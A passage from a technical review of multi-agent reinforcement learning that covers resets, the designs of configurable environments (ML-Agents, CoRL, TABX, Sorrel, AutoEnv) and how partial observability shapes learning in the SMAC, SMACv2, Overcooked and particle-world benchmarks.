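samples, where S is the number of states and Aᵢ is the number of actions available to player i. With one agent, a learner can simply sample every state and action equally often. With several, it has to keep adjusting its choice of samples as the players' policies change. The result is an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium, a shared plan that no player can gain much by abandoning alone.

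The generative model accounts for only part of the improvement. As Li and colleagues explain, an earlier method called V-learning had already replaced the product with a sum using only online access. Its guarantee grows with H⁶ instead of H⁴, a factor of 400 for a 20-step game. These are proven upper bounds, so the difference in practice could be smaller.

Research on games with very large state spaces followed a similar pattern. *RL in Markov Games with Independent Function Approximation* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used local access to obtain a better guarantee than earlier online methods had. Soon afterwards, as Fan and colleagues acknowledge, *Refined Sample Complexity for Markov Games with Independent Linear Function Approximation* (2024) reported a similar guarantee for online access. The case for resets in Markov games is therefore weaker than the local-access guarantee first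 suggested.

Researchers still use generative models to study new kinds of games. *Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (2026) gives a guarantee for a class of games with more general objectives. The number of samples required grows with 1/ε⁴, so halving the error ε takes sixteen times as many samples, compared with four times for Li and colleagues' algorithm.

These guarantees for Markov games don't apply directly to Red and Blue, because they see only part of the grid. An equilibrium may also be a poor result for a team. Fan and colleagues note that it may differ from the best joint policy, since the robots might be able to improve a plan together even when neither can improve it alone.

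### The real world cannot be reset

One objection to resets is that agents outside a simulator cannot return to an earlier state. Vandergrift, Elelimy and White (2026) recall in *RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators* that some researchers called Go-Explore's resets "cheating".

Even returning to the start, which online access assumes is possible, can be difficult. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026), a paper on agents that operate phones, reports that fully resetting a phone takes several minutes. If the agent has posted on social media, resetting the phone cannot undo that. In robotics, a person or a hand-written routine usually has to return the robot to its starting position. *Leave no Trace* (2017) proposed training a second policy to do this.

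Researchers who rely on resets usually argue that the agent needs them only during training. Yin and colleagues, Mhammedi and colleagues, and Tavakoli and colleagues all aim for policies that can run without them. Centralised training similarly uses information that the agents will not have later. Some systems, however, need a simulator while they act. AlphaGo, for example, chooses moves by simulating what might follow from the current position, which is possible because the rules of Go are known.

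Vandergrift and colleagues tested whether the benefit lasts after the resets stop. They used MountainCar, a task in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. For the first two million steps, one agent regularly restarted from random states. When the resets stopped, it quickly overtook an agent trained without them and ended with a better policy.

They conclude that whether resets are legitimate depends on the experiment's purpose. If researchers want the best policy for a simulator, avoiding resets wastes an advantage. If they are using the simulator to study how an agent would learn in the real world, resets make the experiment unrealistic. Training on many copies of the simulator at once also makes it unrealistic, and is much more common. The recent algorithm PQN uses up to 1,024 copies, and Vandergrift and colleagues found that it learned far more slowly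 with one copy than with 128.

Resets can speed up a robot's training in simulation, but once the robot is in the real world, it has to do any further learning without them.

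## How does a configurable multi-agent environment work?

When a closed simulator receives a step call, one block of code moves the agents, determines what each one observes and calculates their rewards. A configurable environment divides this work among separate parts, each of which the experimenter can change through a setting, a file or a short piece of code. How the designers divide the work determines which changes an experimenter can make in isolation.

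Suppose an experimenter wants to narrow one agent's field of view without changing anything else. Some designs require much more editing than others, and in some, the edit also changes other things.

### Changing a simulator from outside

The experimenter may not need a configurable environment, because a wrapper may be enough. A wrapper is code that sits between a closed simulator and its agents. It accepts the same reset and step calls as the simulator, so the learner can use the wrapped simulator without changes. Merrick and colleagues note that SuperSuit, a library of ready-made wrappers, can delay observations or combine several recent frames into one.

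A wrapper could narrow Red's view by blanking out the three squares south of the robot before passing on the observation. The collision rules and rewards stay the same. If Red then learns to behave differently, and does so in repeated training runs, the missing squares must be the reason.

A wrapper can also imitate some rule changes by altering actions before they reach the simulator. Sticky actions work this way in Atari games, and a wrapper could stop Red from ever moving south by replacing "south" with "stay". But a wrapper can't reveal squares that the simulator never returns or change how collisions work.

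### Sensors and policies in Unity

With ML-Agents, Unity's toolkit, a developer builds the world rather than wrapping code around a finished one. The developer places objects in a scene and marks some of them as agents. Each agent gets its observations from sensors, which can return a camera image, a list of numbers, or the results of ray casts, which are straight lines projected from the agent to detect what they hit. A component called the Academy counts the simulation's steps, manages the agents and holds the parameters that can change during a run.

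Each agent's policy has a label called a behaviour name. As Juliani and colleagues explain, agents with the same behaviour name follow the same policy and share their experience during training. The learner trains one policy for both Red and Blue if they are both named "Robot", and two if their behaviour names differ. A single agent can also have more than one policy. In one of the toolkit's examples, an agent learns one policy for low walls and another for high walls, which it can clear only by pushing a block into place and jumping from it.

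The actions for a behaviour name can come from a learning policy, a previously trained network, a hand-written script or a person with a keyboard. An experimenter can therefore pair Red with a scripted Blue without rebuilding the environment.

The developer narrows Red's view by editing Red's sensor, for example reducing the angle of the camera or the spread of the rays. If the sensor still returns the same number of values, the policy network can keep its shape. Removing some rays would shorten the observation, and a network trained on the longer one would no longer fit. Unity's *Changelog* (2026) records that a 2021 update to the toolkit changed the size of one sensor's observations, so existing models that used that sensor needed retraining.

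If Red and Blue have the same behaviour name, they share a policy. Narrowing Red's view then also affects Blue, because the learner trains that policy on the experience of both. The experimenter could give the robots different behaviour names, and so separate policies, but that would be a second change. A fair comparison would then need another pair of robots with separate policies and normal views.

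Varying the angle during training takes more work. The learner runs in Python, outside Unity, and the two programs exchange messages. Python can set only the parameters that the developer has exposed. The developer would have to define a parameter for Red's view and write a script that applies it to the sensor. The training program could then widen or narrow the view at any time, just as it changes gravity.

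The toolkit has gained features for teams of agents since Juliani and colleagues described version 1.0. In March 2021, Unity added agent groups, whose members can receive rewards and end episodes together, and a training algorithm designed for them. Unity added support for the PettingZoo interface a year later.

Recent work on ML Agents has mostly been maintenance. Version 4.0.0 came out in August 2025, and the three updates that followed, up to April 2026, are largely fixes and newer versions of other software. Unity's *ML Agents* manual page lists the last, 4.0.3, as the release for Unity 6.4. Unity's package registry also lists version 4.1.0, which moves the Python side from Gym to Gymnasium.

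Upgrades can affect training speed. In replies to Unity's *ML-Agents 4.0.0 is now available!*, one user measured agents' decisions on a Mac and found them five to seven times slower than with an older version of Unity and the toolkit, but found no slowdown on a Windows machine with an Nvidia graphics card.

### Small functions in configuration files

CoRL, which researchers at the US Air Force Research Laboratory developed with several companies, builds its configurable observations, rewards and end conditions out of functors, which are small functions that can remember values from one call to the next. A step works like this:

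1. The simulator advances the world.
2. Sensors measure the state of each agent's platform, which is the thing it controls, such as a spacecraft.
3. Functors called glues turn the measurements into the agent's observation.
4. Functors called dones check whether the episode has ended for that agent or for everyone.
5. Reward functors each calculate one component of the agent's reward, and the environment adds the components together.

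The dones run before the rewards so that a reward can depend on whether the episode ended in a win or a loss. CoRL also records each component of the reward separately, so an experimenter can check whether an agent earns most of its reward by finishing the task or by collecting some smaller bonus.

Glues can contain other glues. In Merrick and colleagues' version of CartPole, one glue reads the state of the pole and cart, and another glue containing it calculates how far the first number in that state is from a target of zero. A reward functor can then give the agent a smaller reward as this distance grows. The experimenter can change the target without changing the code for the cart's motion.

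A glue could also narrow an agent's view. In simplified form, and with an invented name for the functor, the entry in the agent's configuration file might look like this:

```
"functor": "LimitView",
"wrapped": {"sensor": "ObserveSensor"},
"config": {"angle": 60, "unit": "degrees"}
```

The glues that Merrick and colleagues describe perform general operations, such as subtraction and projection, so someone would probably have to write LimitView in Python. Once it exists, changing the angle takes one edit to a text file. Before the run, CoRL checks the file, including whether the units suit the quantity, which helps catch errors such as an angle entered in metres.

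The experimenter can also replace the fixed 60 degrees with a distribution, such as any angle between 40 and 120 degrees. A component called the episode parameter provider supplies the distribution, and the environment draws a new angle from it for each episode. The provider can change the distribution as training progresses, such as by lowering the minimum angle slightly after each round. If a reward or done condition needs the angle, it can read the value from a shared store, so that all parts of the environment use the same one.

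In CoRL, rewards can take their values from glues, so limiting a glue for this experiment may change the reward as well as the observation. If a reward functor rewards Red for being close to Blue and reads Blue's position from the narrowed glue, Red stops receiving that reward whenever it turns away from Blue. To keep the reward the same, the experimenter has to calculate it from a full measurement that the policy doesn't receive.

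CoRL can work with many simulators, but a configuration file can't change rules that the simulator doesn't expose. When CoRL runs an existing Gym environment, by default it treats the whole environment as one platform, whose sensor reports whatever the step call returned. In that case CoRL has the same limits as a wrapper, though it is better organised.

Connecting a simulator from scratch gives the experimenter more control but takes some programming. For a simple example in which a spacecraft docks along a straight line, Merrick and colleagues had to write a simulator class, a platform, sensors and a controller before the configuration files would work. An agent's file can then stay the same when the simulator changes, as long as someone has written matching sensors and controllers for the new one. Merrick and colleagues want to use this to move agents from a virtual simulation to laboratory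 tests and then to real vehicles.

### Scenarios as data

In TABX, the battle simulator by Lee and colleagues, the reset call takes the settings for units, terrain, scripted opponents and physics as numbers. A graphical editor can produce these numbers for people who would rather place units on a map.

Some of these numbers control detailed behaviour. Terrain comes in elliptical zones. Lava damages the units inside it, swamps slow them down, and bushes hide them from the enemy until they attack or are attacked. Scripted opponents have five skill levels. They always act at random at the lowest level, and one time in a hundred at the highest. Opponents with long-range weapons also retreat sooner at the higher levels.

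Narrowing a unit's view looks easier in TABX than in the other designs. Each unit has a sight angle and sees only what lies within a fan of that width in front of it. To narrow the view, the experimenter enters a smaller angle. TABX fills in zeros for every unit that is out of sight, so the observation keeps its length and the policy network needs no changes.

The sight angle also affects attacks. A unit in TABX strikes the nearest enemy in a rectangular area in front of it, rather than choosing a target by name, and its field of view limits the width of that area. A unit with a smaller sight angle may therefore see less and also hit less. If it loses more battles, the experimenter can't tell which caused the losses. The same applies to healers, which can treat only the allies within their own area.

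A wrapper would make a cleaner experiment because it could narrow an agent's view without changing how far to each side the agent can attack. TABX gives each agent its own orientation and the relative position of every unit it can see. The wrapper could use these to find which units lie outside a narrower angle and replace their details with zeros.

Opponents' tactics similarly depend on their physical attributes. The script treats any unit with a speed of 1.4 or more as an assassin, which tries to get behind its target. Raising a scripted farmer's speed from 1.1 to 1.4 therefore also changes its tactics. Configuration files make such changes quick, but the experimenter still has to know what else each number controls.

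TABX also lets the experimenter choose which teams fight each other. The step call accepts actions and returns rewards for both teams, so a trained team can replace the scripted one without any change to the simulator. Lee and colleagues used this to set teams trained with different algorithms against each other.

### The cost of recompiling

TABX passes scenarios in as data partly for speed. It uses JAX, a Python library that compiles numerical code into a program for a graphics processor, or GPU. The compiled program can run many copies of an environment at once, but compiling it takes time. JAX compiles a function when it first runs, and has to recompile it if array sizes change or if someone changes a value the compiler treated as a constant.

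SMAX, a simplified StarCraft-style simulator that also uses JAX, must be recompiled for each new scenario. TABX avoids this by making the scenario an input to the program. It also keeps each array the same size across scenarios. If the program has room for ten units and a scenario needs only six, the other four places hold inactive units.

Compiling each new scenario separately can take up most of a training run. As a hypothetical example, suppose compilation takes 20 seconds and the simulator computes 100,000 steps per second. A training run of 50 million steps then needs 500 seconds of simulation. Compiling one scenario adds 20 seconds, but compiling 100 adds 2,000 seconds, which is four-fifths of the total. A training method that tries a new scenario in every episode would spend nearly all its time compiling.

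Lee and colleagues measured the speed of TABX and SMAX across 100 randomly generated scenarios, including compilation time. TABX was consistently and substantially faster, and its speed changed little with the number of units. The test favored TABX because it used a new scenario at every reset, whereas someone who trains on a single scenario compiles SMAX only once.

When Lee and colleagues kept the scenario fixed, TABX ran at least as fast as SMAX with small teams. With larger teams, it was slower when only a few copies of the environment ran at once, but the gap shrank as they added copies. They attribute the slowdown to TABX's more detailed rules. SMAX mostly checks the distance between units, while TABX also accounts for fields of view, attack areas and terrain.

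Padding may add computation. TABX checks for collisions between pairs of units, and 10 units form 45 pairs, while 20 form 190. A program with room for 20 units might have to process all 190 pairs even when only 10 units are present.

In the invented example, if each TABX step took a fifth longer, the run would last 620 seconds regardless of the number of scenarios. SMAX would take 520 seconds with one scenario and 620 with six, so TABX would be faster with seven or more.

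The two simulators also differ in ways that no setting controls. Lee and colleagues recreated three SMAX scenarios in TABX, matching the units and actions as closely as they could. Most were harder to learn in TABX, where agents have to turn and aim as well as get within range. In the battle of five units against six, though, the TABX agents started out behind but overtook the SMAX agents after about two million steps. Copying a scenario's settings into another simulator may therefore not reproduce its results.

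Unity can change a parameter while the world is running, without recompiling, but Python and Unity have to exchange messages at every step. Juliani and colleagues timed version 1.0 with both programs on the same machine. A step took 0.8 milliseconds in the simplest environment, which had one agent that observed a single number. It took 9.2 milliseconds (about 108 steps per second) with four agents that each observed a colour image of 84 by 84 pixels.

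### Giving each agent its own senses

In a gridworld like Red and Blue's, it would be simplest to store each robot's field of view with the robot. *Sorrel* (Gelpí, Ju and colleagues, 2025), a gridworld framework for social scientists, works this way. Each agent has an observation specification that determines what it sees and in what form, a model that chooses its actions, and an action specification that lists what it can do. Objects such as food and walls belong to the world and can change over time. For example, food might grow back after an agent has eaten some.

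An experimenter can narrow Red's view in Sorrel by giving Red a different observation specification and leaving Blue's unchanged. The two robots can also use different models, such as a neural network that receives a grid of numbers and a language model that receives the same squares as text. A person can also play as one of the agents. Users define all this in Python rather than in configuration files. Sorrel started with only two ready-made environments, so it saves less work for someone who wants an existing benchmark.

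Gelpí and colleagues chose this structure because they expect social scientists to care most about differences between agents. They also wanted to reduce the amount of programming these researchers have to do. Building new environments in Melting Pot, a large collection of environments for studying social behaviour, requires knowing two programming languages, Python and Lua.

What an agent sees also depends on how the environment presents it. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *AutoEnv*, separate the content of an observation from its format. Their system produces environments for testing language-model agents and builds each one in three layers:

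- BaseEnv contains the states, the actions, the rules, the rewards and the conditions for ending an episode.
- ObsEnv decides which parts of the state to reveal to the agent.
- SkinEnv turns that information into text or an image.

An experimenter can narrow the agent's view by changing only ObsEnv. They can also change SkinEnv while keeping the information the same, to test whether the agent does worse with a picture than with a description. Eight of the 36 environments in AutoEnv's test set use misleading descriptions, such as poison that restores health, so the agent has to learn the rules from experience instead of guessing them from the words.

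AutoEnv also shows how cheap environments have become to build, at an average of $4.12 each. A language model writes a design from a short theme, and coding agents turn the design into the three layers and repair any errors. Of 100 themes, 65 led to environments that passed the system's checks. One check runs a weaker and a stronger language model in the new environment. If the weaker one consistently earns more reward, the system discards the environment, since its rewards probably have little to do with skill. AutoEnv's formal model has a single agent, so it would need extending to describe Red and Blue.

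The table lists what an experimenter would have to edit to narrow one agent's view in each design.

| Design | What to edit | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Wrapper | New code that blanks part of the observation | It can only narrow the view, unless the simulator returns extra information |
| ML-Agents | The agent's sensor, plus a parameter and a script if the angle should change during training | Agents with the same behaviour name share a policy, and a shorter observation needs a new network |
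| CoRL | One entry in a configuration file, once a suitable glue or sensor exists | Rewards that use the same glue change too |
| TABX | The unit's sight angle, passed in at reset | The attack area may shrink with the view |
| Sorrel | The agent's observation specification | A smaller observation may need a different model |
| AutoEnv | The ObsEnv layer | The formal model has only one agent |

### Rewards that come with the rules

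AutoEnv separates observations from rules but leaves the rewards in the same layer as the rules. Much of the software for multi-agent learning also keeps rules and rewards together. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) examines five widely used tools: PettingZoo, OpenSpiel, RLlib, MARLlib and EPyMARL. All five let a researcher swap one environment for another through a common interface, but an environment's code generally determines both what happens after the agents act and how much reward they get.

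A researcher who wants to try a new reward scheme usually has to modify or wrap each environment separately. MARLlib, for example, includes cooperative versions of several environments, each of which replaces the original reward code. To add a different scheme, its developers would have to write another set of versions.

Maisonhaute and colleagues somewhat overstate the difficulty for simple reward schemes. The PettingZoo step call returns every agent's reward, so a single wrapper could average the rewards and give each agent the average in any environment that uses the interface. This is harder when a reward depends on something the step call doesn't return. If both robots receive a point when the corners are covered, a wrapper can't determine from the rewards alone which robot got there first.

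The MARLKIT framework handles rewards by having the environment report events. For example, when the robots Red and Blue act, the environment might report to Red that it has reached a corner and to Blue that it has moved. Each event has a default value, and a separate reward model determines each agent's final reward. The model can give each agent the total value of its own events, give every agent the average, or subtract one agent's gain from the others' rewards. The researcher can switch between these options without changing the environment.

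In MARLKIT, a researcher can similarly attach a communication model to the agents, such as one that sends each agent's observation to all the others. Red and Blue could then share what they see while the grid and its rules stay the same. None of the five tools has a separate communication part that a researcher can turn on or off. In some PettingZoo environments, for example, agents send messages as part of their actions, and the environment delivers those messages in the observations.

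Maisonhaute and colleagues call MARLKIT a proof of concept. They wrote it in Java, but most multi-agent tools use Python, so few existing environments will work with it directly. Its reward models also depend on the events that an environment's designer included. If a researcher wants to reward Red for leaving a corner free for Blue, and the environment doesn't report that event, someone still has to edit the environment's code.

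## How does what each agent can see change what it learns?

Agents learn to use what they see only if it helps them earn reward. In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), for years the most popular test of cooperative learning, many agents could earn little extra reward by using what they saw.

SMAC has 14 StarCraft II battle scenarios, called maps. A separate agent controls each unit on one side, and a script built into the game controls the enemy. Each agent sees only what is within a fixed distance of its unit. By 2022 the best algorithms won nearly all their battles on most maps, which seemed to show that teams could learn to coordinate with limited information.

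### Winning without looking

Ellis and colleagues checked this by training one set of policies in the usual way and another that received only the time step and the agent's identity. The second set were open-loop policies, so each unit could learn little more than a schedule, such as moving left for ten steps and then attacking.

The experiments used QMIX and a second algorithm, MAPPO (multi-agent proximal policy optimisation). MAPPO trains policies using a critic, a network that estimates how much reward will follow from the current situation. If an action turns out better than the critic estimated, MAPPO makes that action more likely. The critic received the full state during training, even when the policies received almost nothing, but it is not used in the battles after training.

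| Result without observations | Maps |
|---|---|
| MAPPO did as well as with observations | bane_vs_bane, 3s5z, 1c3s5z, 2s3z |
| MAPPO did much worse than with observations, but still won often | 8m_vs_9m, 27m_vs_30m |
| MAPPO learned nothing, but QMIX did well | 2c_vs_64zg |
| Neither algorithm learned a good policy | 3s5z_vs_3s6z, corridor, 6h_vs_8z, 5m_vs_6m |

Most of the map names list the units. On 3s5z, each side has three stalkers and five zealots, and on 5m_vs_6m, five marines fight six. On corridor, six zealots have to block a narrow passage against 24 zerglings. The last row lists the only four maps on which observations were essential for both algorithms.

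The enemy's position still had some effect on what units did under the open-loop policies. SMAC gives each unit a list of permitted actions, which includes attacking an enemy only when that enemy is in range, and Ellis and colleagues kept this list for the test. Without it, a fixed schedule of actions might have won less often.

They also tested how much the value estimates of trained QMIX teams depended on observations. They recorded thousands of battles, hid every feature of the units in the recordings, and trained a new network to reproduce the original team's estimates. This left the network with little information except how long the battle had lasted. Its typical error was still below 12% of the average value on every map they tested except 5m_vs_6m.

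A small error suggests that battles on the same map unfolded in much the same way each time. It doesn't prove that a unit can ignore what it sees, because the values of a good action and a bad one may differ by less than the error.

### Why a schedule can be enough

In an environment with no randomness, a team can replay a fixed sequence of actions, as the Brute did in Atari games. If each agent repeats its part of the best team's play, the team earns the same reward without using any observations, so limits on what the agents can see make no difference.

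Randomness doesn't always force agents to use what they see. On Red and Blue's grid, one move in ten fails. Suppose the robots also start on random squares. If the marked corners are always the north-west and the south-east, Red can alternate between north and west for fifty steps while Blue alternates between south and east. Extra moves push a robot harmlessly against the wall, so both almost always reach the marked corners without looking at anything.

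Agents need observations only when chance changes which actions are best. If the simulator marks a random pair of corners in each episode, the robots can't rely on a fixed sequence of moves to take them straight there.

Even then, the robots may not need each other's information. If both can see the marks, each can work out where to go. If only Red can see them, Blue has to find out where to go from Red's movements or a signal. Ellis and colleagues use the term "meaningful partial observability" for cases where one agent sees something that another needs for its choice and cannot infer for itself.

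SMAC has little partial observability. Units can see further than they can shoot and the armies start close together, so a unit can usually find a target without help. Much of what one unit sees is also visible to its allies.

### Random armies

Ellis and colleagues made three changes in SMACv2:

- Before each episode, the simulator draws every unit's type at random from three possibilities. Armies of equal size get the same mix of types, and a larger enemy army gets extra units drawn in the same way.
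- The units start in random positions. On some maps the enemy's positions mirror the team's, and on others the team starts in the centre with enemies along the four diagonals.
- Sight and attack ranges differ by unit type, as they do in the original game. SMAC had given every type the same ranges. The exception is a minimum attack range of 2, because units that fight at close quarters were otherwise too hard to control.

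In SMACv2, a unit's type and starting position are no longer known in advance. Open-loop policies failed on every SMACv2 map, including those where QMIX and MAPPO often won. Hiding all the features raised the error in predicted value by at least 12% of the average value on the SMACv2 maps tested, compared with at most 7% on the original maps.

These results show that units in SMACv2 need their own observations. They are weaker evidence about whether units also need their teammates' observations. MAPPO did no better than independent PPO (IPPO), which is similar except that each agent's critic receives only that agent's observations. This hints that units mostly don't need what their teammates see.

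### Only the first to spot an enemy

Ellis and colleagues added a setting that hides enemies from part of the team so that units depend on one another. The first unit to spot an enemy can see it normally from then on. The simulator makes one random draw for each other ally. With probability p, that ally can also see the enemy whenever it is in range. Otherwise, the enemy stays invisible to that ally for the rest of the episode.

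On average, 1 + 5p units in a team of six can then see a given enemy at close range. That is one unit at p = 0, 3.5 at p = 0.5, and all six at p = 1.

Teams came close to mastering some of the maps at p = 1 but struggled to reach even modest win rates at p = 0, and p = 0.5 was about as hard. Ellis and colleagues suggest that half the team seeing an enemy is not enough because units need to agree on targets. At p = 0.5, all six units can see a particular enemy only one time in 32. The gap between p = 0 and p = 1 was generally smaller for QMIX than for MAPPO.

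The gap between p = 0 and p = 1 depended on other settings. It was small until Ellis and colleagues removed the list of permitted actions, which had revealed to units which enemies were in range. They also gave the team six units against five, because in even battles the agents seemed too focused on basic skills for the choice of target to matter much.

It's also unclear whether the setting changes only what units see. At one point, Ellis and colleagues describe p = 0 as the case where only the first ally to see an enemy "can target it". If the simulator also stops the other allies from attacking, some of the gap comes from restricted actions rather than missing information. The sight angle in TABX raises the same problem.

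### An audit of 37 scenarios

Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, looked for similar weaknesses in a wider range of environments. They trained teams in 37 scenarios with IPPO and, except in the original Overcooked, MAPPO. Each algorithm trained some agents with memory and some without. They then applied four tests:

- Memory: agents with memory earn significantly more than agents without it, and their actions depend on their history.
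- Private information: what one agent has seen and done helps predict a teammate's action, beyond what the teammate's own history and current observation reveal.
- Simultaneous coordination: two agents' actions at the same step are related in a way that their current observations don't explain.
- Coordination over time: one agent's past helps predict a teammate's next action, beyond what the teammate's own past reveals.

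The table shows how many scenarios passed each test. SMAX, the simplified StarCraft-style simulator, appears twice because it has versions of both the original maps and the SMACv2 maps.

| Environment | Scenarios | Memory | Private information | Simultaneous | Over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle world | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| SMAX, original-style maps | 9 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| SMAX, SMACv2-style maps | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
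| MaBrax (jointed robots) | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Hanabi (card game) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Overcooked | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| OvercookedV2 | 11 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| Total | 37 | 16 | 26 | 24 | 30 |

Memory brought a significant gain in only 16 of the 37 scenarios, although the trained agents' actions depended on their history to some extent in all of them. Tessera and colleagues conclude that success on these benchmarks often doesn't require the kind of reasoning the benchmarks are meant to test.

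A memory test can fail even when memory is useful, however. In Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and have to rely on hints, so remembering earlier hints should help. Tessera and colleagues attribute the failed test to the learning algorithms, IPPO and MAPPO, which used memory poorly in that game.

A pass can also be misleading, because agents with memory have a different kind of network from memoryless agents. Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025) found in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* that in some simulated walking tasks, agents with memory but incomplete observations beat memoryless agents that saw the full state. Something about the network other than its ability to recover hidden information must have helped.

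Tao and colleagues recommend changing what an agent observes while keeping everything else as similar as possible. In the game Battleship, for example, one agent learns only whether its last shot hit a ship, while another sees a grid of all its earlier hits and misses. If the second agent scores higher, a better memory could help the first.

### Measuring private information

The private information test uses conditional mutual information, which measures how much one thing helps predict another when some facts are already known. For agents i and j, the quantity is

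I(τᵢ, oᵢ ; aⱼ | τⱼ, oⱼ)

Here τ is an agent's past observations and actions, o is its current observation, and aⱼ is the action agent j takes now. The value is zero if Red's history doesn't help an observer who already knows Blue's history predict Blue's action. Tessera and colleagues divide this value by the remaining uncertainty about Blue's action, which gives a number from 0 to 1.

This measure is flawed because its true value is always zero when the agents act separately, as they do in all 37 scenarios, even if Blue has learned everything it knows from watching Red. Blue chooses its action from its own history, perhaps with some independent randomness, so an observer who knows that whole history can't predict Blue's action any better by also looking at Red's history.

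A positive estimate must then come from an incomplete record of Blue's history or from errors in the calculation. Tessera and colleagues use summaries instead of full histories, and they acknowledge that their estimates are biased, especially for long histories. To correct for this, they shuffle each agent's actions within an episode and recalculate. But shuffling also breaks the link between Blue's actions and its own observations, so the shuffled data may not have the same bias as the real data.

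The test of coordination over time avoids this problem because it leaves out Blue's current observation. If Blue has just seen Red move, Red's past can help predict what Blue does next. The memory test is also unaffected because it depends mainly on reward. But the private-information results are at best a rough sign that agents rely on what their teammates know.

### A kitchen with a hidden recipe

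Tessera and colleagues' best evidence for the private information test comes from Overcooked, a cooking game also used to test how agents work with new partners. Two agents carry ingredients to pots and deliver the finished dishes. In the original version, both see the whole kitchen, so each can plan from the current state without information from the other.

*OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) limits how far each agent can see and hides some of the information the agent needs. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) lists the other main differences: the simulator picks the recipe at random, one agent may know it when the other doesn't, and a button can reveal it. In one layout, Demo Cook Simple, only one agent sees the recipe. The other has to infer the dish from its partner's behaviour, particularly the ingredients the partner carries and puts in the pot (*Grounded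 Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, 2026).

The share of layouts that passed the private information test rose from 20% in Overcooked to 82% in OvercookedV2. Tessera and colleagues take this as confirmation that the test works, because it detected a change the designers had made on purpose.

The two groups of layouts differ in other ways, though. The 11 in OvercookedV2 include the five old layouts and six new ones. The new layouts can't account for the whole increase, because even if all six passed, at least three of the old ones must have passed as well, compared with one before. But Tessera and colleagues also used larger networks for OvercookedV2 and trained agents in four ways instead of two. A layout passed if any agent trained in any of these ways did, so the OvercookedV2 layouts had more chances to pass.

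Memory didn't significantly help in any OvercookedV2 layout. In Demo Cook Simple, where an agent might benefit from remembering what its partner was carrying, agents with memory typically scored about 61 points lower than agents without it. Hiding the recipe left agents short of information, but these algorithms didn't learn to make up for that by using memory.

### Narrow channels in a particle world

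The clearest differences in the audit come from the particle world, a set of simple tasks in which agents move among landmarks on a flat surface. Tessera and colleagues compared three of these tasks using MAPPO agents with memory.

In Speaker-Listener, the speaker can see the goal but can't move, and the listener can move but doesn't know the goal. The listener can learn about the goal only through a message channel with three values. This task showed the strongest coordination over time, with the speaker's past accounting for more than 15% of the uncertainty about the listener's next action.

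In Simple Reference, both agents move, and each sees the other's goal. They can exchange messages through a wider channel with ten values. Information about the goals is available at every step, so agents have little need to remember it. They used history less than agents in the other two tasks, and that use fell during training, but agents with memory still earned more reward than agents without it.

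In Simple Spread, the agents have to cover different landmarks and can't send messages, so each has to judge from the others' movements which landmarks they are heading for. Agents relied on their history most in this task, and the estimates of private information were also highest.

Tessera and colleagues conclude that information bottlenecks have the largest effect on how agents coordinate. An agent that can always see the information it needs reacts to the present situation, while one that must get it through a narrow channel or from a teammate's movements attends more to what its teammates do over time.

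This is a plausible explanation, but the three tasks differ in more than what agents can see. The speaker can't move, for example, and the agents in Simple Spread have a different goal. A better test would widen the channel in Speaker-Listener from three values to ten and keep the rest of the task unchanged. If the bottleneck explains the speaker's strong influence over time, that influence should weaken with the wider channel.

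How much agents rely on their observations also affects how well they cope with noisy ones. Tessera and colleagues added random noise to the observations of agents without memory in Simple Spread and Simple Reference. Performance fell more in Simple Spread, where the agents' actions depended more closely on what they currently saw.

### Did SMACv2 make teammates more useful?

The audit found private information flow in two of the three SMACv2-style maps and six of the nine original-style maps, or 67% of each. Tessera and colleagues suggest that the redesign "may not have widened this gap as intended". If so, randomizing the armies and starting positions made the battles less predictable without making units depend more on one another.

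That is possible, but the audit tested SMAX, not SMACv2 itself. *JaxMARL* (Rutherford, Ellis and colleagues, 2023) describes SMAX as an "approximate reimplementation" with simpler dynamics and an enemy that is harder to exploit. The original-style maps are reimplementations too, so they may not share the weaknesses of the StarCraft II versions. Memory helped on all nine of these maps.

The two groups also ran different tests. Ellis and colleagues randomised armies and starting positions in SMACv2 mainly to defeat open-loop policies, and this worked. To make units depend on their teammates, they added the setting in which only the first unit to spot an enemy is sure to see it. None of the audit's SMACv2-style maps, which have 5, 10 and 20 units, uses that setting. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration* (2026) describes the 10-unit map as having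 random unit types and starting positions.

The audit included only three SMACv2-style maps, so one more pass would have raised the share from 67% to 100%. The result also applies only to teams trained with IPPO and MAPPO. The audit did not include QMIX, which performed better when enemies were hidden in Ellis and colleagues' experiment.

For now, the comparison between p = 0 and p = 1 is better evidence that hidden information matters in SMACv2. Ellis and colleagues changed one setting and measured how often the teams won, so their result doesn't depend on an estimate of information flow.

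### When it helps to train with the full state

An experimenter can also change what the critic sees. This affects how the agents learn, but gives them no extra information when they act. Centralised training often gives the critic the full state, though more information may not always help.

*Attention-Based Recurrence for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Stochastic Partial Observability* (Phan, Ritz and colleagues, 2023) uses a small problem called Dec-Tiger to show how the full state can mislead. Two agents face two doors, one of which hides a tiger. Each agent loses one point when it listens, and listening indicates the correct side 85% of the time. The team earns 20 points if both agents open the safe door, loses 50 if both open the tiger's door, and loses 100 if they open different doors.

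Suppose the tiger is on the right and each agent has listened once. One agent heard the tiger on the left, and the other heard it on the right. The agents have learned to act alike, and they have one action left.

| Joint action | Value if the tiger's position is known | Value given what the agents heard |
|---|---|---|
| Both listen | −2 | −2 |
| Both open the left door | 20 | −15 |
| Both open the right door | −50 | −15 |

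The two reports cancel out, so each door is equally likely to hide the tiger. Opening either one has an average value of (20 − 50)/2 = −15, and the best choice is to listen again. A learner that calculates values from the tiger's true position will instead favour opening the left door, even though the agents cannot know it is safe.

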